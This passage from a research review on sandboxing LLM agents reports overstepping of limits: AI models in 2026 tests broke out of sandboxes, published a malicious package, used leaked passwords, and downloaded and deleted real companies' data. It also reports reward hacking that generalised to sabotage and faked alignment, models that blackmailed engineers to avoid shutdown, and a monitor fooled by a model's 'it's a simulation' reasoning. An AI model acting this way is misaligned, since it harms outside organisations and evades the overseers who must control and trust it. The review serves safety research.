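SafePred improved both safety and task success, which few methods in the earlier sections did. But Chen and colleagues class every WASP attack as a short-term risk, so the best results provide little evidence of foresight over many steps. On the long-term tasks in OS-Harm, compliance rose from 93.2% to 100%. They report a success rate of 35.0% for those tasks, but their overall and short-term figures imply only about 25%, compared with 22.7% for the unguarded agent. Success also depended on the world model. With four of the six models they tried, success on OS-Harm stayed between 19% and 24%, and they found that weaker models often misclassified reasonable exploration as dangerous.

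Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, repeated this kind of test with newer models. When agents could consult predictions but were free to ignore them, safety on office-style digital tasks fell for two of four models. A compulsory check, which blocked actions with risky predictions, did better on the same tasks (all scores out of 100):

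| Agent's model | Safety, no prediction | Safety, compulsory check | Completion, no prediction | Completion, compulsory check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The check made all four models safer here, but it required processing about six times as much text, and two models completed noticeably fewer tasks. In simulated household tasks, the share completed safely rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell from 28% to 21% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

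Zhao and colleagues also corrupted the predictions on purpose, and some of the safety gains remained. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent stop and reconsider, whatever the prediction is. A correct prediction can also be useless for safety. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a world model that predicts a successful software update but omits that nobody has verified the update's source.

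### A boundary left open

A sandbox protects the real world only if its boundary holds, the agent knows whether it is inside, the habits it learns while exploring don't carry over to its real-world actions, and people can recognise and undo any harm outside it. Events in 2026 tested all four conditions.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems. Each model had to find a secret on a fictional company's machine as part of a security exercise. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. For the test, the models also ran without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

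Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its user records and deleted some data. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 each broke into an unrelated organisation's system.

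Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Its later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as serious. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

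An agent may also break out of its sandbox. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes an OpenAI test agent that did so and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Sometimes testers deliberately give an agent outside access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

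All of these violations happened during evaluation, so separate counts for training and deployment would miss them.

### Reality mistaken for a simulation

In most of the earlier methods, engineers or a switching rule decided when exploration was allowed. A language-model agent that acts more boldly in a sandbox decides this itself, based on what it observes.

Mythos 5 misjudged the evidence that it was acting on the real internet. During the incident, it clearly recognised such evidence after only about 1% of its actions and explained most of the rest as part of an elaborate simulation. For example, when security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. But when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, they attributed 79% of it to real systems.

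Anthropic then replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the package and added evidence that the internet was real. The model said that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in roughly 45%, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

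Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly treated it as within the scope of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the company's system 69% of the time. A business record showing that the company was real made almost no difference. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, with most of the remaining actions being harmless reads, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. An agent therefore needs to check what it is allowed to do in the real world, as well as recognise when it is acting there.

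In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so these runs don't show how often they would mistake a real system for a simulation. But even rare mistakes of this kind could lead to many dangerous actions. Suppose an agent takes a dangerous action in 30% of the tasks it believes are simulated and in none it believes are real. If it mistakes one real task in 1,000 for a simulation, a million real tasks will lead to about 300 dangerous actions.

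### Habits that leave the sandbox

Rolling back a sandbox restores its files, but it does not undo any training the model has done on what happened there. Exploration is useful only if the agent retains something from it, and separating exploration from execution relies on the agent retaining knowledge without also becoming reckless in the real world.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) is evidence against that assumption. Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks and trained it on coding tasks that allowed them. The model learned to cheat and also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and try to sabotage code. Standard safety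 training on chat-style prompts improved its behaviour in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

When the training prompt presented reward hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. One interpretation is that a model told that cheating is allowed does not learn to see itself as a rule-breaker.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same pattern. Misalignment rose when models began to hack, but models trained with prompts that permitted hacking scored close to models that had never learned to hack. Training a model on documents that said hacking was allowed did not give this protection, even though the model stated that belief when questioned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misalignment until some feature of the context triggers it, so a model that passes its tests may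 still misbehave elsewhere.

Good habits can also generalise beyond the training task. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models on fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on this test to about zero, although giving advice is different from acting. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. So making a sandbox more like the real task will not necessarily improve behaviour outside it.

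The link between these studies and the 2026 incidents is still uncertain. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to hack rewards carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did. This shows that training a model to hack rewards can cause such behaviour, but Anthropic found no single root cause for what Mythos 5 did. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, it had excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the environment was a simulation, but it did so less often as training went on. Anthropic suggests that training mostly in simulations may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

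Worries about stagnation also influenced which version of Mythos 5 Anthropic released. Anthropic had trained one version partly on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. It released a version trained without them, because employees found that version more usable and there was weak evidence that the impossible tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers that decision a mistake and no longer thinks the tasks were a major cause of laziness.

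### Actions that no backup can reverse

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 agent tools by how reversible their effects are. Of the 203 that do more than read information, 115 were classed as hardest to undo. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 with AI assistance, he agreed with 75 and rated most of the others as harder to reverse than the draft labels did.

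An agent can fully undo a change only if someone saved the earlier state, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A sent email can't be fully undone once somebody reads it. Restoring even a private file can be difficult, because the old copy may erase work that a colleague has done since.

Agents can also do damage while trying to recover. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that charges a customer $1,200 but loses the connection before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, the customer pays twice. In the main tests, agents using two small open models completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions. When a confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying duplicated an external effect in 53% of trials. Two commercial models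 showed a similar gap.

Rollback can cause an agent to repeat a real-world action. If an agent returns to a snapshot from before a payment, its restored files have no record of the payment, and it may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that restoring a checkpoint is safe only if the system keeps a separate record of the effects it has already had on the outside world.

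Harm can't be undone until someone notices it. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. When one of the company's monitoring systems could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the monitor also accepted the claim that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

### What engineers can secure

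The boundary is the easiest of the four assumptions to secure. A sandbox with no network route and no real passwords would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, whatever the models believed. Instructions are a much weaker barrier. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. However, an isolated agent cannot practise tasks that depend on the internet.

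Engineers may not be able to guarantee that an agent can tell the real world from a sandbox, but they can make safety depend less on whether it does. They can keep its access rights the same whatever it believes and give it a safe way to stop. The Opus 4.6 model tried eight times to abandon its impossible task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a command for ending the task without penalty, the model used it in every replay that began when its target disappeared. Stopping served the same purpose as the baseline policy in earlier sections, but these agents had started without such a fallback.

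Some mistakes can also be made reversible. In UndoBench, agents recovered every time on three tasks where the server recognised repeated requests and ignored them. Only approval before an action protects against disclosures and other irreversible effects, but it interrupts ordinary work. Waghmare and Sufi applied an approval rule to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs, and it would have required human approval 1,904 times.

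Engineers can do least about the assumption concerning which habits carry over from training. Removing tasks that reward cheating and training models to accept failure both seem to help, but engineers cannot yet test which habits a model will take into an unfamiliar situation.

So far, the evidence of failure comes mainly from tests with weakened safeguards. In Anthropic's four incidents, each model worked alone on its assigned task and did not try to hide what it did. The more serious concern is that future agents will recognise a sandbox and behave well only there. Anthropic considers this possible, although none of the four incidents showed it. If they do, good behaviour in a sandbox will no longer be evidence that an agent is safe to release.
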